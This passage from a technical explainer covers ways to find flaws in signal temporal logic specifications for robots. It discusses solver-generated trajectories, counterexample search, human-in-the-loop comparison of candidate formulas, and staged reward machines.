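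For seven ISO 34502 formulas, the solver needed two to four intervals and took 0.2 to 9.9 seconds. Breach, a widely used tool that searches by improving robustness, found no trajectory within 600 seconds for three of the formulas and took 9 to 39 seconds for the other four. The new method was slower than a competing tool on one navigation task, taking 32.5 seconds instead of 16.5.

If the solver finds no satisfying trajectory, one may still exist with more intervals or with a robustness below the method's tolerance, which was 0.1 in these tests. The method also needs a model simple enough to encode. A single trajectory may look fine even when the formula is wrong. For the patrol robot with the swapped operators, the solver might return a trajectory in which the robot drives to g and stays there for the rest of the minute, which also satisfies the intended formula.

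### Searching for unwanted behaviour

The designer can make the search more useful by writing down something that should follow from the formula. If φ is the formula and ψ the expected consequence, the solver looks for a trajectory that satisfies

φ and not ψ.

For the patrol robot, ψ could be "come within 1 m of g at some time in the last 10 seconds". The robot that leaves after one long stay is then a counterexample, with a combined robustness of min(1, 5) = 1. Sato and colleagues' method can search for such counterexamples. If none exists, φ guarantees ψ in the model, but the designer still has to think of ψ.

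Hurley and colleagues suggest generating varied trajectories that only just satisfy the formula, since these may be edge cases worth examining. They did not test this. The method could reveal misplaced thresholds, but it would miss the four unwanted trajectories at the start of this section because they all have the highest possible score.

Designers can also compare several candidate formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool that finds examples allowed by some candidates but not others. The user accepts or rejects each example, and the tool normally eliminates a candidate after two of these judgments contradict it. The user therefore doesn't have to work out everything a formula allows.

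They tested the tool with linear temporal logic, which has neither real-valued signals nor time limits in seconds. Fifty participants, who did not need to know the logic, chose formulas for three descriptions of flashing lights and got 56% right. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic got 43% and 44% right on the same problems. However, the trained participants had to write the formulas themselves, while the tool's users chose from a list that included the correct one. The improvement was significant only for the problem "red is on exactly once".

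The tool can also help users notice that every candidate is wrong. In a separate test with text-matching patterns for dates, none of the four candidates was correct. Only 26% of participants who read the patterns noticed this, compared with 66–70% of those who judged examples. Applying this approach to STL would require a solver that can find trajectories satisfying one formula but not another.

### Revising the formula

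When an unwanted trajectory appears, the designer has to correct the formula and search again, because the corrected formula may still allow another unwanted trajectory or make the task impossible. The designer swaps the operators back for the patrol robot and shortens the outer window by two seconds for the loading arm.

Errors in the order of steps may be easier to avoid if the designer specifies the task in stages. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses short STL formulas to detect when each stage is complete and a reward machine to give rewards for moving from one stage to the next. One of its tasks is to pick up a key and then open a door. The parcel robot could have separate stages for collection and delivery, so reaching the table first would not count as a delivery.

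Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also use separate STL formulas to evaluate complete runs. These can expose a mistake in the reward, unless the designer makes the same mistake in both the reward and the formulas. If a task uses several reward machines at once, their framework takes a weighted sum of the rewards, so the designer must again choose how much each part counts.

If the model contains only a sensor's readings, generated trajectories do not reveal that the sensor is misleading. For the heated room, the solver could produce many trajectories with a steady 22 °C reading, and none would look wrong. The designer has to include the actual room temperature in the model as a separate signal and check it with a second thermometer away from the radiator.
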